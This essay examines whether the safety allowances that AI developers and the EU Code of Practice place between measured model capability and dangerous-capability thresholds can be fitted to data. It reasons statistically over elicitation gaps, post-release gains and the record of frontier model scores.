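# Can safety allowances for AI capability be fitted to data?

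## What a capability allowance is and what it would mean to calibrate one

Companies that build the most advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or automating AI research. Most have also published capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which they plan to apply stronger safeguards. A model that scores below a threshold may still be above it, because testers may have failed to draw out everything the model can do, and users often get more out of a model after release than its developer did before. Developers and regulators therefore want some distance, called a capability allowance, between the measured capability and the threshold. How large the allowance should be is partly a statistical question, and it is doubtful that the existing data are enough to answer it.

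In February 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, determined that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the company's AI R&D-4 threshold (Anthropic, 2026). A model would reach that threshold once it could do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for the company. Anthropic added that confidently ruling the threshold out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". The policy then in force, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), also required the chief executive and a designated officer to conclude that the model was "sufficiently below" the threshold. The company attached no number to "sufficiently", so how far below was enough was decided by judgement alone.

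An allowance has to cover up to three gaps. The elicitation shortfall is the difference between what a model did in a test and what it could already have done with better prompting, better tools or more computing power. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as taking the best of several attempts, although it thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low. Post-release enhancement is the gain when somebody later builds better tools around the existing model, prompts it more cleverly or trains it further. The growth allowance covers more capable successor models that arrive before the next assessment. It matters when a decision stays in force for a period, such as a decision to keep training under the current safeguards until the next round of tests. A decision about one finished model needs to cover only the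 first two gaps.

### What calibration adds

Let M be the measured capability, A the allowance and T the threshold. The developer keeps its current safeguards only if M + A is no higher than T. Let C be the highest capability that actually turns up before the next assessment. The error that the allowance must absorb is then

C − M = elicitation shortfall + post-release enhancement + growth.

An exceedance occurs when C is greater than M + A. Calibrating the allowance means choosing A so that exceedances happen with a stated probability, say 5%, which makes A the 95th percentile of the error C − M. This also limits the chance that a model crosses the threshold unnoticed, which is the outcome people care about. If M + A is no higher than T, an unnoticed crossing requires an exceedance, so its probability is at most 5%.

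Adding up three separately cautious numbers does not give this result. Suppose, for illustration, that the three gaps are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of one unit. Covering each gap at its own 95th percentile takes 1.64 units above its average, or 4.9 units in all. The 95th percentile of their sum is only 2.8 units above the average, because the three gaps are rarely all large at once. If they always rose and fell together, the full 4.9 would be right. An analyst therefore needs to know how the gaps are correlated as well as how large each one is. There is some reason to expect a correlation, because if testers missed a lot of what a model can do, later users can probably extract a lot from it.

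The alternative to calibration is convention, which means choosing a number that seems prudent, is easy to remember and can be applied in the same way by everyone. Other fields use such conventions, and the partial factors in structural codes (multipliers that raise a design load or lower a design strength) began partly as codified habit. A conventional allowance may well be large enough, but nobody knows how often to expect it to fail, so nobody can tell whether three failures in twenty assessments would be bad luck or a sign that the number is wrong. A calibrated allowance has a stated failure rate that can be checked against results. Calibration still requires judgement, because the choice between a 5% and a 0.1% chance of exceedance depends on how much harm an exceedance could do, and that can't be determined from records of past model releases.

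### The safety margin in the EU Code of Practice

The most explicit official request for an allowance comes from the EU. Its AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models on the market. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers those providers a voluntary way to comply. The experts who chaired the drafting of its Safety and Security chapter assumed that the duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

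Under Measure 4.1 of that chapter, a signatory defines measurable risk tiers in terms of model capabilities, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable, "incorporating a safety margin". The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the text, gives the wording. The margin must "be appropriate for the systemic risk" and must take into account "potential limitations, changes, and uncertainties" in three areas:

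- the sources of risk, for example "capability improvements after the time of assessment";
- the assessments themselves, for example "under-elicitation of model evaluations or historical accuracy of similar assessments";
- the effectiveness of safeguards, for example "mitigations being circumvented, deactivated, or subverted".

The entries on sources and assessments match the gaps defined above. A capability allowance does not cover the uncertainty in the entry on safeguards, which is about whether protections hold once a model is known to be dangerous.

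The phrase "historical accuracy of similar assessments" comes close to a request for calibration. To weigh that accuracy, a signatory needs a record of earlier assessments and of what the assessed models later proved able to do, and it must decide which of those assessments count as similar. But the signatory only has to take this accuracy into account. Measure 4.1 doesn't specify a size for the margin, a probability of exceedance or a method for keeping the record, so a signatory could satisfy the wording with a paragraph of reasoning.

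Two other measures are relevant to the size of the margin. Measure 1.1 requires signatories to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have already reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may use forecasts pooled with other providers. These estimates are close to the data needed to set a growth allowance. Measure 7.2 requires signatories to report "details of the safety margins incorporated" to the EU's AI Office, along with the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would fail. The AI Office is bound by confidentiality rules, so the most useful record of margins may be one that outside statisticians cannot see.

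California's Senate Bill 53 also requires large developers to publish a framework. Its clause on thresholds, reproduced in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), requires them to describe how they define and assess thresholds, but it has no counterpart to the European margin.

### Buffers in developers' frameworks

The oldest and best-known figure comes from the first version of Anthropic's policy (2023), which aimed for a safety buffer of 6x in "effective compute". Effective compute expresses all improvements in training as the amount of computing power that would have produced the same gain with unchanged methods. A 6x buffer therefore means that the tests should trigger when a model would still need six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous level. The company would test after every 4x increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch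 improvements in fine-tuning and tools.

The published reason for the 6x buffer was that it exceeded the 4x interval between tests, so training could safely continue while evaluators worked. The 4x interval was meant to limit how far a model could overshoot between tests. Both reasons are sensible, but neither draws on a record of past errors. The rule also left little room for error. A model that only just fails to trigger the tests can grow by 4x in effective compute before the next round, which leaves a factor of 6/4, or 1.5, for everything else. If the testers had also missed abilities equivalent to a doubling of effective compute, the total would be 8x, which exceeds the buffer. To calibrate the buffer, Anthropic would have needed to know how common misses of that size were in 2023.

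A year later Anthropic reported that it could not show that the buffer existed. Its evaluations in one domain had not been designed to establish the 6x distance, and it wrote that "our current techniques aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions". It had relied on empirical observations and rough predictions instead. It thought the risk was minimal while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. At the same time it lengthened the testing interval from three months to six, because hurried testing produced poor elicitation. More careful tests shrink one component of the allowance, the elicitation shortfall, but the longer interval increases the others by giving enhancements and successor models twice as long to accumulate.

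By May 2025 the assessment procedure no longer included the 6x. Anthropic kept 4x in effective compute as a trigger for full retesting and added a second trigger, six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and elicitation methods. It counted these in calendar time because it had no metric for their effect. The tests had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". A calibrated rule would put probabilities on "unlikely" and "surprising". Anthropic said it included "headroom" for the possibility that someone would modify or steal a model in the following months, but conceded that estimating such effects was "very difficult given the state of research today". For AI research it also used a lower checkpoint, the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. It reasoned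 that a model that fell short of the checkpoint could not be near the real threshold. The distance between the checkpoint and the threshold is also an allowance, though its size is left implicit.

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026. In the version that took effect on 8 July, the sections on thresholds and risk reporting contain no compute multiple to serve as a buffer. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, so it asks for strong arguments for safety, with a published Risk Report every three to six months. Some of the growth allowance is now part of the threshold for automated research, which can be met if Anthropic observes *or expects* a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due to automation. In Anthropic's example, a year that would normally bring a 9x effective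 scale-up would bring about 81x.

Google DeepMind has described the purpose of its buffer more clearly than its size. In the February 2025 version of its framework, it planned "early warning evaluations" with an alert threshold that would flag when a model might reach a critical level before the next round of tests. It would test more often or move the alert threshold if it judged from the rate of progress that "our safety buffer is no longer adequate". This is a growth allowance with a rule for revising it, but the passage does not give a starting value or explain how to test whether the buffer is adequate. Google DeepMind (2025) later wrote that it applies safeguards before a model reaches a critical level, and in April 2026 it added another kind of threshold, the Tracked Capability Level, in certain domains.

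AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes OpenAI as treating "any one-time capability elicitation in a frontier model" as a lower bound on the model's capability. A lower bound gives the direction of the measurement error but not its size. The rewritten framework dates from April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that it was still the foundation of the company's approach to severe risks.

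### How the frameworks treat later gains

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) scored the policies of twelve companies from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion was how a company accounts for post-training enhancements when it judges a model's capabilities. Seven of the twelve scored 10% or below, which on the paper's scale means a bare acknowledgement or nothing. Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, at 50% each. Anthropic's score was based on its May 2025 policy, which included the "headroom" it could not estimate. Microsoft's was based on its promise to re-evaluate models at least every six months to see what fine-tuning and new tools had added.

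The top companies scored better on elicitation at the time of testing. OpenAI scored 90% for describing its methods, and Anthropic and Microsoft scored 75%, though five companies scored zero. Leading developers had evidently thought more about getting the test right than about what happens to a model afterwards. Only Anthropic and the Korean company Naver set testing intervals in both time and performance. Naver's rule was to test every three months or after a sixfold increase in performance.

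Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments and did not examine internal practice, so a company may do more or less than its policy promises. They also scored whether a process was present, not how good it was, so even a perfect score would not have shown that a company's margin was the right size.

They also found that eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or below on stating thresholds in numbers, and many relied on phrases such as "meaningful uplift". This is a bigger problem for calibration. If a threshold has no position on a scale, the distance to it has no unit, and a percentile has nothing to refer to. Fitting an allowance to data requires a scale on which many models have scores, and there are two public scales of this kind.

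### Two scales for stating an allowance

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), produced by the research group Epoch AI, which tracks trends in the field, combines models' results on many benchmarks into one score per model. Epoch fits a statistical model in which every AI model has a capability C, every benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a, and the expected result is 1/(1 + exp(−a(C − D))). A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score about half, and the expected score rises along an S-shaped curve as capability increases. The method can compare two models that were never run on the same benchmark, as long as results from other models link the benchmarks they were run on. The zero point and units are arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful, and an allowance on this scale is a number of points. Anthropic keeps an internal version, the AECI.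 The index measures general capability, and a model can be better at virology or hacking than its overall score suggests, so an allowance in ECI points would have to cover that difference as well.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures capability by time horizon. It times skilled people on a collection of tasks, most of them in software, and runs the models on the same tasks. It then fits a curve for each model relating the chance of success to the logarithm of the time people needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. A horizon of ten hours means that the model succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person ten hours, however long the model itself spends on them. Horizons have tended to grow by doubling, so an allowance on this scale is most naturally a multiplier. Suppose a developer set its threshold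 at 40 hours and measured a model at 10, two doublings below. If horizons doubled every six months and the next assessment were six months away, growth alone would account for one doubling, leaving a factor of two to cover both the elicitation shortfall and everything that users might add after release.

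## How many observations a fitted allowance needs, and how many exist

Suppose a developer has recorded the errors from n past assessments. Each error, C − M, is the amount by which the highest capability found later exceeded the measurement. The developer wants an allowance that covers the 95th percentile of such errors, and the obvious candidate is the largest error so far. A short calculation, valid for any distribution of errors, gives the number of past errors needed to make this choice safe.

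### The requirement without an assumed distribution

By definition, any one error has a 95% chance of falling below the 95th percentile. If the errors are independent draws from a distribution that doesn't change, the chance that all n of them fall below it is 0.95^n, and in that case even the largest is too small to serve as the allowance. In every other case at least one error lies above the 95th percentile, so the largest is big enough. The developer's confidence that its largest past error covers the 95th percentile is therefore

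1 − 0.95^n.

This comes to 94.9% for n = 58 and 95.2% for n = 59, so 95% confidence requires 59 past errors. The statistician Samuel Wilks published the general method in 1941, and *Nonparametric Tolerance Limits*, a chapter of statistical tables, gives the sample sizes for other percentiles and confidence levels. Covering the 90th percentile requires 29 observations, and the 99th requires 299. If the analysts use the second largest error instead of the largest, perhaps because they suspect a botched test, covering the 95th percentile requires 93 observations.

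With 13 past errors, the confidence is 49%. Samples that seem large enough in other settings also fall short. In an example from the statistical software company SigmaZone, the full range of 25 observations covers 95% of the population with only 35.8% confidence. That range has two ends, but an allowance needs only the upper one, for which 25 observations give 72% confidence.

A different calculation seems to require fewer past errors. If the n past errors and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, each of the n + 1 is equally likely to be the largest, so the next error exceeds the past maximum with probability 1/(n + 1). That probability is 7% for n = 13 and 5% for n = 19. This calculation needs only 19 errors rather than 59 because its 5% is an average over all the records the developer might have ended up with, some with a large maximum and some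 with a small one. With 59 errors, the developer can be 95% confident that the maximum in its actual record covers at least 95% of future errors. A regulator that sets an allowance once and applies it for years needs this stricter guarantee, because an unlucky record would leave the allowance too small for the whole period.

The same arithmetic applies to checking an allowance that was chosen by convention. If the allowance has a true failure rate of p, the chance that it holds in all of 13 assessments is (1 − p)^13, which falls to 5% when p is about 21%. Thirteen successes are therefore too few to distinguish an allowance that fails once in a hundred times from one that fails once in five. By the same 5% standard, it takes 59 assessments without a failure to show that the rate is below 5%, and 2,995 to show that it is below 0.1%. Failures are more informative but still limited evidence,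 because an allowance with a true failure rate of 5% would fail three or more times in twenty assessments about 8% of the time.

| Past cases (n) | Confidence that the largest error covers the 95th percentile | Chance that the next error exceeds the largest | Highest failure rate consistent with no failures (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 25% | 63% |
| 6 | 26% | 14% | 39% |
| 13 | 49% | 7% | 21% |
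| 23 | 69% | 4% | 12% |
| 59 | 95% | 2% | 5% |

### What assuming a distribution adds

A developer with 13 errors can still reach 95% confidence if it assumes they follow a normal distribution. It estimates the average and standard deviation from all 13, then sets the allowance at the average plus 2.67 standard deviations. If it knew both quantities exactly, 1.64 would be enough. The difference covers the chance that the 13 observations gave too low an average or too small a spread. The multiplier falls to 2.02 with 59 observations and rises to 3.71 with six. Structural engineers use similar rules when they have tested only a few components.

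In exchange, the developer has to trust the normal curve in a region where it has no data. The largest of 13 observations typically lies near the 93rd percentile, and anything beyond that is extrapolation from the middle of the distribution. If the true distribution had the same standard deviation but heavier tails (Student's t with three degrees of freedom), the normal curve would give a larger allowance than needed at the 95th percentile, 1.64 standard deviations instead of 1.36. At the 99.9th percentile it would give 3.1 when 5.9 was needed, so an allowance meant to fail once in a thousand cases would fail about six times. The normal assumption is therefore fairly harmless for a developer that can tolerate a 5% failure rate, but dangerous for one whose threshold concerns mass-casualty weapons and that wants a much lower rate. A sample of 13 would rarely show which curve was right.

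Other methods assume something about the shape of the distribution without specifying which distribution it is. *Extended Hanson-Koopmans*, a guide to the cmstatr software package for analysing tests of composite materials, describes one that computes a limit from just two of the ordered observations. For a lower limit, such as one on a material's strength, the method requires −log F to be convex, where F(x) is the fraction of the population below x. For an upper limit on an error, it requires −log(1 − F) to be convex, which holds only if the upper tail is no heavier than that of an exponential distribution. The method needs fewer observations because it rules out the very large errors that a capability allowance is supposed to cover.

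### Counting frontier releases

The growth allowance has the longest public record. As of 1 September 2026, Epoch AI lists 13 reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering) that set a record on its capability index when they came out, from OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It also lists 10 non-reasoning models that set records for their group, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Pooling the lists gives 23 models, but five of the non-reasoning models never led the overall index because a reasoning model already had a higher score when each came out. Epoch keeps the lists separate because the reasoning frontier has risen more than twice as fast.

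The number of observations depends on what counts as one. Epoch AI analyzed how long each model stayed on top and counted 17 overall leaders after GPT-4 up to June 2026, with a median lead of about seven weeks. The index covered 168 models by then, well over 59, but most were small or well behind the frontier and would not have needed an allowance. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) checked its conclusions on several versions of the data. One kept only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Another carried the best score forward to every day between records, which turns 13 reasoning records into more than 600 daily values without adding any information.

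METR's time-horizon record is about as short. When METR re-examined its statistical methods in March 2026, it refitted the results of 20 models, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.3-Codex.

A growth allowance also concerns change over a period, and 13 records give only 12 steps between them. If the next assessment is six months away, the relevant observation is how far the frontier moves in six months, and there are even fewer of those. The time from GPT-4's release to March 2026 contains six complete, consecutive half-years. By Epoch's September scores, the best available model gained 0.0, 0.3, 10.1, 6.0, 7.3 and 8.6 points in them. Only the last three half-years fall entirely within the reasoning period. The gains also depend on where the boundaries fall. The third half-year ended two days after OpenAI released o1-mini, and if it had ended three days earlier, its gain would have been 3.5 points instead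 of 10.1. Overlapping half-years would give more numbers, but neighbouring ones would share most of their days and therefore most of their information.

Waiting for enough data would take years. Reasoning records arrived every 53 days on average, and at that pace the count would reach 59 in early 2033. Collecting 59 half-year intervals would take until the 2050s. The process producing the data would also have to stay the same throughout.

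### Why 13 records are worth fewer than 13 observations

The Wilks calculation requires independent draws, and record-setting models are not independent. Ten of the 13 came from OpenAI, and six of those have GPT-5 in their names: GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro. Companies don't usually disclose which releases share an underlying model, but GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro are clearly not separate attempts to build a frontier system. Grouping the 13 by series leaves six: o1, Gemini 2.5, o3, GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Fable 5.

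Treating each series as a single observation is probably too harsh, since GPT-5.5 Pro scored 12 points above GPT-5. Survey statisticians have a formula for such in-between cases. If errors within a series have a correlation of ρ and errors in different series have none, the effective sample size is

n / [1 + ρ(Σm²/n − 1)],

where m is the number of models in each series. For these six series, Σm²/n is 47/13, or 3.6. A correlation of 0.5 then gives an effective sample of 5.6, and a correlation of 0.2 gives 8.5. The formula is exact for the precision of an average and only a rough guide for a maximum, and nobody has measured ρ. Still, any plausible value puts the confidence below the 49% calculated for 13 independent errors. With six independent observations it would be 26%.

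The list of records is also a selected sample. Each record must beat the previous one, so the list leaves out every frontier model that fell short, and a model can enter it partly because its estimated score came out a little high. The number of steps also depends on how companies choose to release their models. If OpenAI had never offered GPT-5 Pro, which beat GPT-5 by 0.3 points, the list would have one fewer step, but the frontier would have moved just as far.

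Each score also has a margin of error. The 90% bands on the reasoning records are between 2.8 and 6.4 points wide, with a median of 4.9, while the median step from one record to the next is 2.2 points. GPT-5 has no band, but only because Epoch AI's *Methodology* fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. Every other band describes a model's position relative to those two. If a record counted as a new observation only when its band lay entirely above that of the last one counted, six would remain: o1-mini, o1, o3, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro. This rule is strict, because models share benchmarks and the difference between two scores may be better known than either score. But the looser rule, which counts any increase, produces a list that changes after the fact.

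Epoch AI fits all the scores jointly, so adding models or benchmarks can change old scores and, with them, which models set records. In the data behind the analysis of leaders, Claude Fable 5 scored 161.00, just below GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.29, so it did not set a record. By September, Claude Fable 5 had 162.48 and GPT-5.5 Pro had 161.71, which made Claude Fable 5 a record-setter. In Epoch AI's earlier data on models up to December 2025, GPT-5.2 was two points behind Gemini 3 Pro, but by September it was slightly ahead. Old scores can also become more precise. GPT-4's uncertainty band was 18 points wide in the earlier data and 9 points wide in September.

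| What counts as one observation | Number |
|---|---|
| Any model with an index score | 168 |
| A record among reasoning or among non-reasoning models | 23 |
| An overall leader after GPT-4 | 17 |
| A record-setting reasoning model | 13 |
| A series of record-setting reasoning models | 6 |
| A reasoning record clear of the last one's error band | 6 |
| A complete half-year since GPT-4 | 6 |
| A complete half-year within the reasoning period | 3 |

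METR has the same difficulty within each measurement. Its suite has about 230 tasks, but they belong to about 80 families of similar tasks. METR therefore gives tasks from large families less weight and computes its confidence intervals by resampling whole families first. Those intervals often extend by a factor of two in each direction. That is one doubling, as large as the entire growth component in the earlier example of a ten-hour model and a 40-hour threshold.

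A few tasks can also move a score a long way. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of almost 12 hours on the full suite and just over 7 hours on the private tasks alone. The difference came almost entirely from a handful of public research-engineering tasks where it did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the high scores are legitimate, so the difference looks like small-sample noise. Reasonable alternatives to METR's curve lower recent models' horizons by up to 35%, and correcting for errors in the human task times might lower them by around 30%, though METR could not rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%. If such errors inflate every model's horizon by a similar proportion, they cancel when an analyst compares two models, but they still affect a developer's comparison of one model with a fixed threshold.

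### Measurements of the elicitation shortfall

For the elicitation shortfall, one observation is a pair of results for the same model at the same date, one from a developer's test and one that better methods available at the time would have produced. Several studies come close to providing such pairs. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI, cites METR's 2024 finding that on certain agentic tasks, better elicitation changed results much more than switching model versions did. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) measured the effect of letting a model use more computing power and resubmit its answers, and cites four other sources, including METR and the UK AI Security Institute, on how far testers' effort can shift a score. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) compared scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps, on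 a common benchmark of assistant tasks.

That makes six sources, and a wider search would surely find more. They can't be combined into a sample of six errors, let alone 59, because they vary different things (prompts, tools, computing budgets) on different tasks and report the effects in different units. The gains also depend on the subject. In the study of computing budgets, the benefit was weak on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, and the study could not determine whether the models lacked the knowledge or the test setup was a poor fit. The study describes its results as a conservative lower bound because it used one simple scaffold and left out more elaborate strategies, so a shortfall measured this way is likely to be too small.

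Studies with very large samples can still contain few observations of the kind an allowance needs. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* describes a study by Gringras (2026) of 62,808 test results on safety benchmarks, which found small scaffold effects once the question format was held constant. Those results came from only six models. They measure the effect for those six quite precisely, but a prediction for a seventh model would rest on a sample of six. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* also reports an audit by Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) of 4,766 evaluation papers, which found a median gap of 10.85 ECI points. This gap measures how far published evaluations lagged behind the frontier at the time, partly because they used older models. Although the audit is large and recent and its result is already on the right scale, it does not measure how much a competent tester missed in a given model.

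Epoch's table has one small series that is closer to the right quantity. OpenAI sells "Pro" versions of some models, which spend more computing power on each answer. The Pro version outscores the standard one by 0.5 points for o3, 0.3 for GPT-5, 1.8 for GPT-5.2, 2.1 for GPT-5.4 and 3.0 for GPT-5.5. A tester who examined only the standard version would have missed roughly this much from one source, the extra computing power. Five cases from one company give 23% confidence that the largest gap covers the 95th percentile, and the gaps are small compared with the error bands. Taken at face value, though, the gaps mostly grow over time, which would mean that the cases are not exchangeable and that the next gap has more than a one-in-six chance of being the largest yet. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* was designed to test the hypothesis that scaffolds matter less for more capable models, which would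 be a trend in the opposite direction. Both could be true, because tools and computing power are different ways to improve a model's performance.

Developers can produce this kind of data on purpose, unlike growth data. METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its time-horizon paper. At that rate, measuring 59 models would take one engineer about one to three and a half years, which a large developer could easily afford. Finding 59 models that resemble the next one is harder. Most would have to be old or small, so they would be poor stand-ins if the shortfall changes with capability.

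### Measurements of post-release enhancement

Public data show some of the effect of further training after release, because developers often update a model and keep its name. Epoch AI's September table lists two or more dated versions of 14 models, excluding a Qwen model that Alibaba split into two variants. Between the earliest and latest versions, 13 models gained points and one, GPT-4, lost 4.3 between March and June 2023. The median change was a gain of 1.9 points. The largest gain was 7.9 points, for Gemini 1.5 Flash between May and September 2024. When Epoch launched the index, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon, so that gain would correspond to about one and a half doublings in four months.

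Fourteen cases would give 51% confidence if they were independent, but they are not, because five are Google models, four are OpenAI models and three are from DeepSeek. For most of the 14, the error band is wider than the change. A bigger limitation is that these are updates by the original developer, which can test the new version before releasing it. Regulators worry about enhancements that other people make after release, with better tools, prompts or fine-tuning, without a new assessment first.

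A usable observation needs two scores for the same unchanged model, one from the time of release and a later one with the best tools then available. Benchmark tables are poorly suited to recording such pairs. In Epoch's data, GPT-5.5 has the same index score, 158.63, at its lowest and highest reasoning settings, because the index gives each model one score however people run it. The elicitation studies mostly compare methods at one time, so they can't show whether a gain was already possible when the developer ran its tests (a shortfall) or only became possible later (an enhancement). There appear to be almost no public, properly dated pairs for enhancement of frontier models by outsiders.

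### Adding the components together

Calibrating the whole allowance also requires an estimate of how the three gaps are correlated. That estimate needs models with measurements of at least two of the gaps, and the data above include few such models. For example, none of the 14 updated models appears in the five Pro pairs.

Even a much better record would leave a wide range of possible allowances. If researchers had measured all three gaps for 13 independent models and found a correlation of 0.5 between each pair of gaps, the 95% confidence interval for each correlation would run from about −0.07 to 0.82. Across that interval, the allowance in the earlier illustration would range from 2.6 to 4.6 units. That is almost as wide as the original range, which ran from 2.8 units for independent gaps to 4.9 for gaps that moved together.

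## Why a trend fitted to past releases may not hold for the next

Thirteen records are too few to give a 95th percentile directly, so most forecasters fit a trend instead. The trend line uses all the records, and the scatter around it indicates how far the next one might fall from the line. But to use the trend this way, forecasters have to assume that the next release will come from the same process as the earlier ones. An analyst can check that assumption on the Epoch Capabilities Index using two models from the autumn of 2026.

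### A straight line through 13 records

Epoch AI's scores for the 13 record-setting reasoning models rise from 136.6 for o1-mini to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5. A least-squares fit of score against release date, which minimizes the total squared distance between the line and the scores, gives a slope of 14.2 points a year, in agreement with Epoch's figure of 14. The residual standard deviation (the typical distance of a record from the line) is 1.16 points.

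The 95% prediction interval for a new record on date t₀ is

ŷ ± 2.20 × s × √(1 + 1/n + (t₀ − t̄)² / Σ(t − t̄)²),

where ŷ is the height of the line on that date, s is 1.16, n is 13 and t̄ is the average release date. The three terms under the root cover the scatter of the new record, the uncertainty about the height of the line, and the uncertainty about its slope. The slope term grows as the forecast moves away from the middle of the data. The multiplier is 2.20 rather than the familiar 1.96 because s is itself an estimate.

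The line gives 165.8 (interval 162.8 to 168.8) for 15 September 2026 and 167.9 (164.8 to 171.0) for 9 November.

Until then the method had worked well. A line fitted to only the first seven records, the last of which is from October 2025, gives a score of 160.1 for 9 June 2026, with an interval from 155 to 166. Claude Fable 5 came out that day and scored 162.5.

The next two records were higher. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in the November issue of *The Epoch Brief*, report 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November. Astra is a borderline miss at most, depending on its release date. Its score is 0.2 points above the upper limit for mid-September, but the limit rises with time and passes 169 on about 21 September. Stewart (2026), in the October issue, was already describing Astra's behaviour on a benchmark on 8 October,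 when the upper limit was 169.7.

The line missed Claude Fable 5.2's score by much more. The score, 174, is 6.1 points above the line and 3 points above the top of the interval. At the line's rate of 14.2 points a year, that gap is about five months of progress, and the line would not have reached 174 until mid-April 2027. If the line were right and its errors normal, the chance of a record this high would have been about one in a thousand.

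The same miss would have made a fitted growth allowance too small. Suppose a regulator had assessed the frontier at 162.5 on 9 June 2026 and planned its next assessment for 9 November. The 95th percentile of the forecast for November was 170.4, so the allowance would have been 7.9 points. The frontier actually rose by 11.5 points.

### Whether the scale changed

The comparison is flawed because Epoch AI changed how it calculates the index after publishing the table of 13 records and before the newsletter that reported the score of 174. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) introduced a version that gives a probability distribution for each model's score and allows direct comparisons, such as a 72% probability that Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. Refitting the line properly would require all 15 scores from the new method.

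Bogaart and colleagues put the average change in score at about one point for models stronger than GPT-4. If all 13 old scores rose by a point, the forecast would also rise by a point, and Astra would fall inside the interval for any date in September. Claude Fable 5.2 would still be 2 points above it. A change in the slope of the scores would affect the forecast more than a uniform shift, because the forecast extrapolates that slope. If the update lowered the oldest of the 13 scores by one point, raised the newest by one point and moved the others in proportion, the upper limit for 9 November would be 172.5, which is still too low.

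The new method may also have problems at the top of the scale. Tim H (2026) points out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that an S-shaped curve never reaches an expected score of exactly 100% at any finite capability. An analyst therefore has to replace perfect results with something slightly lower, and the choice of replacement affects the model's estimated capability. Perfect results are most common among the strongest models, so the score of 174 is less certain than it looks, though Epoch treats it as above the earlier trend for reasoning models. Bogaart and colleagues also caution that it is "just one data point".

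One data point can be enough to show that an interval was too narrow, but it can't show why. Claude Fable 5.2 might be an unusually high draw from a distribution with heavier tails than the normal curve, a single jump followed by growth at the old rate, or the first sign of a steeper slope. Each would call for a different allowance next time.

### Which curve predicts best

A quadratic curve, which allows steady acceleration, fits the same 13 records about as well as a straight line, with a residual standard deviation of 1.15 instead of 1.16. It predicts 169.6 for 9 November, with an interval from 165 to 174 that just includes Claude Fable 5.2. An analyst in June would have had no reason, from the 13 records alone, to prefer the curve whose interval turned out to be wide enough.

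Epoch AI compared curves more systematically in April 2026, using four measures of capability: its own index, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight curves to each measure. These included a single straight line, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, a line with one breakpoint chosen by an algorithm, several accelerating curves, and a hyperbola that becomes infinite on a particular date.

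To imitate forecasting, Epoch fitted each curve to the data up to some date, measured its errors on the releases that followed, then added one more observation and repeated the process. It had decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their average error over the next six months. It then dropped observations one at a time to check whether a different curve would rank first.

The two separate lines did best on three of the four measures. Reasoning models had a one-off jump in performance and then a slope two to three times as steep. But several accelerating curves also did well on each measure, so Epoch could not determine a growth rate. Epoch described its ranking method as approximate and not a formal statistical test.

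The two-line model also relies on knowing that reasoning models are a separate group, which no forecaster knows in real time. It can describe the break once a few reasoning models exist, but it could not have predicted it. Without that knowledge, a forecaster could have fitted a line to the five models that had led Epoch's index from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For 17 December 2024, the date of OpenAI's o1, that line gives 129.8, with a 95% interval from 124 to 135. o1 scored 142.7. The miss of 12.9 points is much larger than the one for Claude Fable 5.2, and equals more than two years of progress at the 6 points a year that Epoch gives for non-reasoning models.

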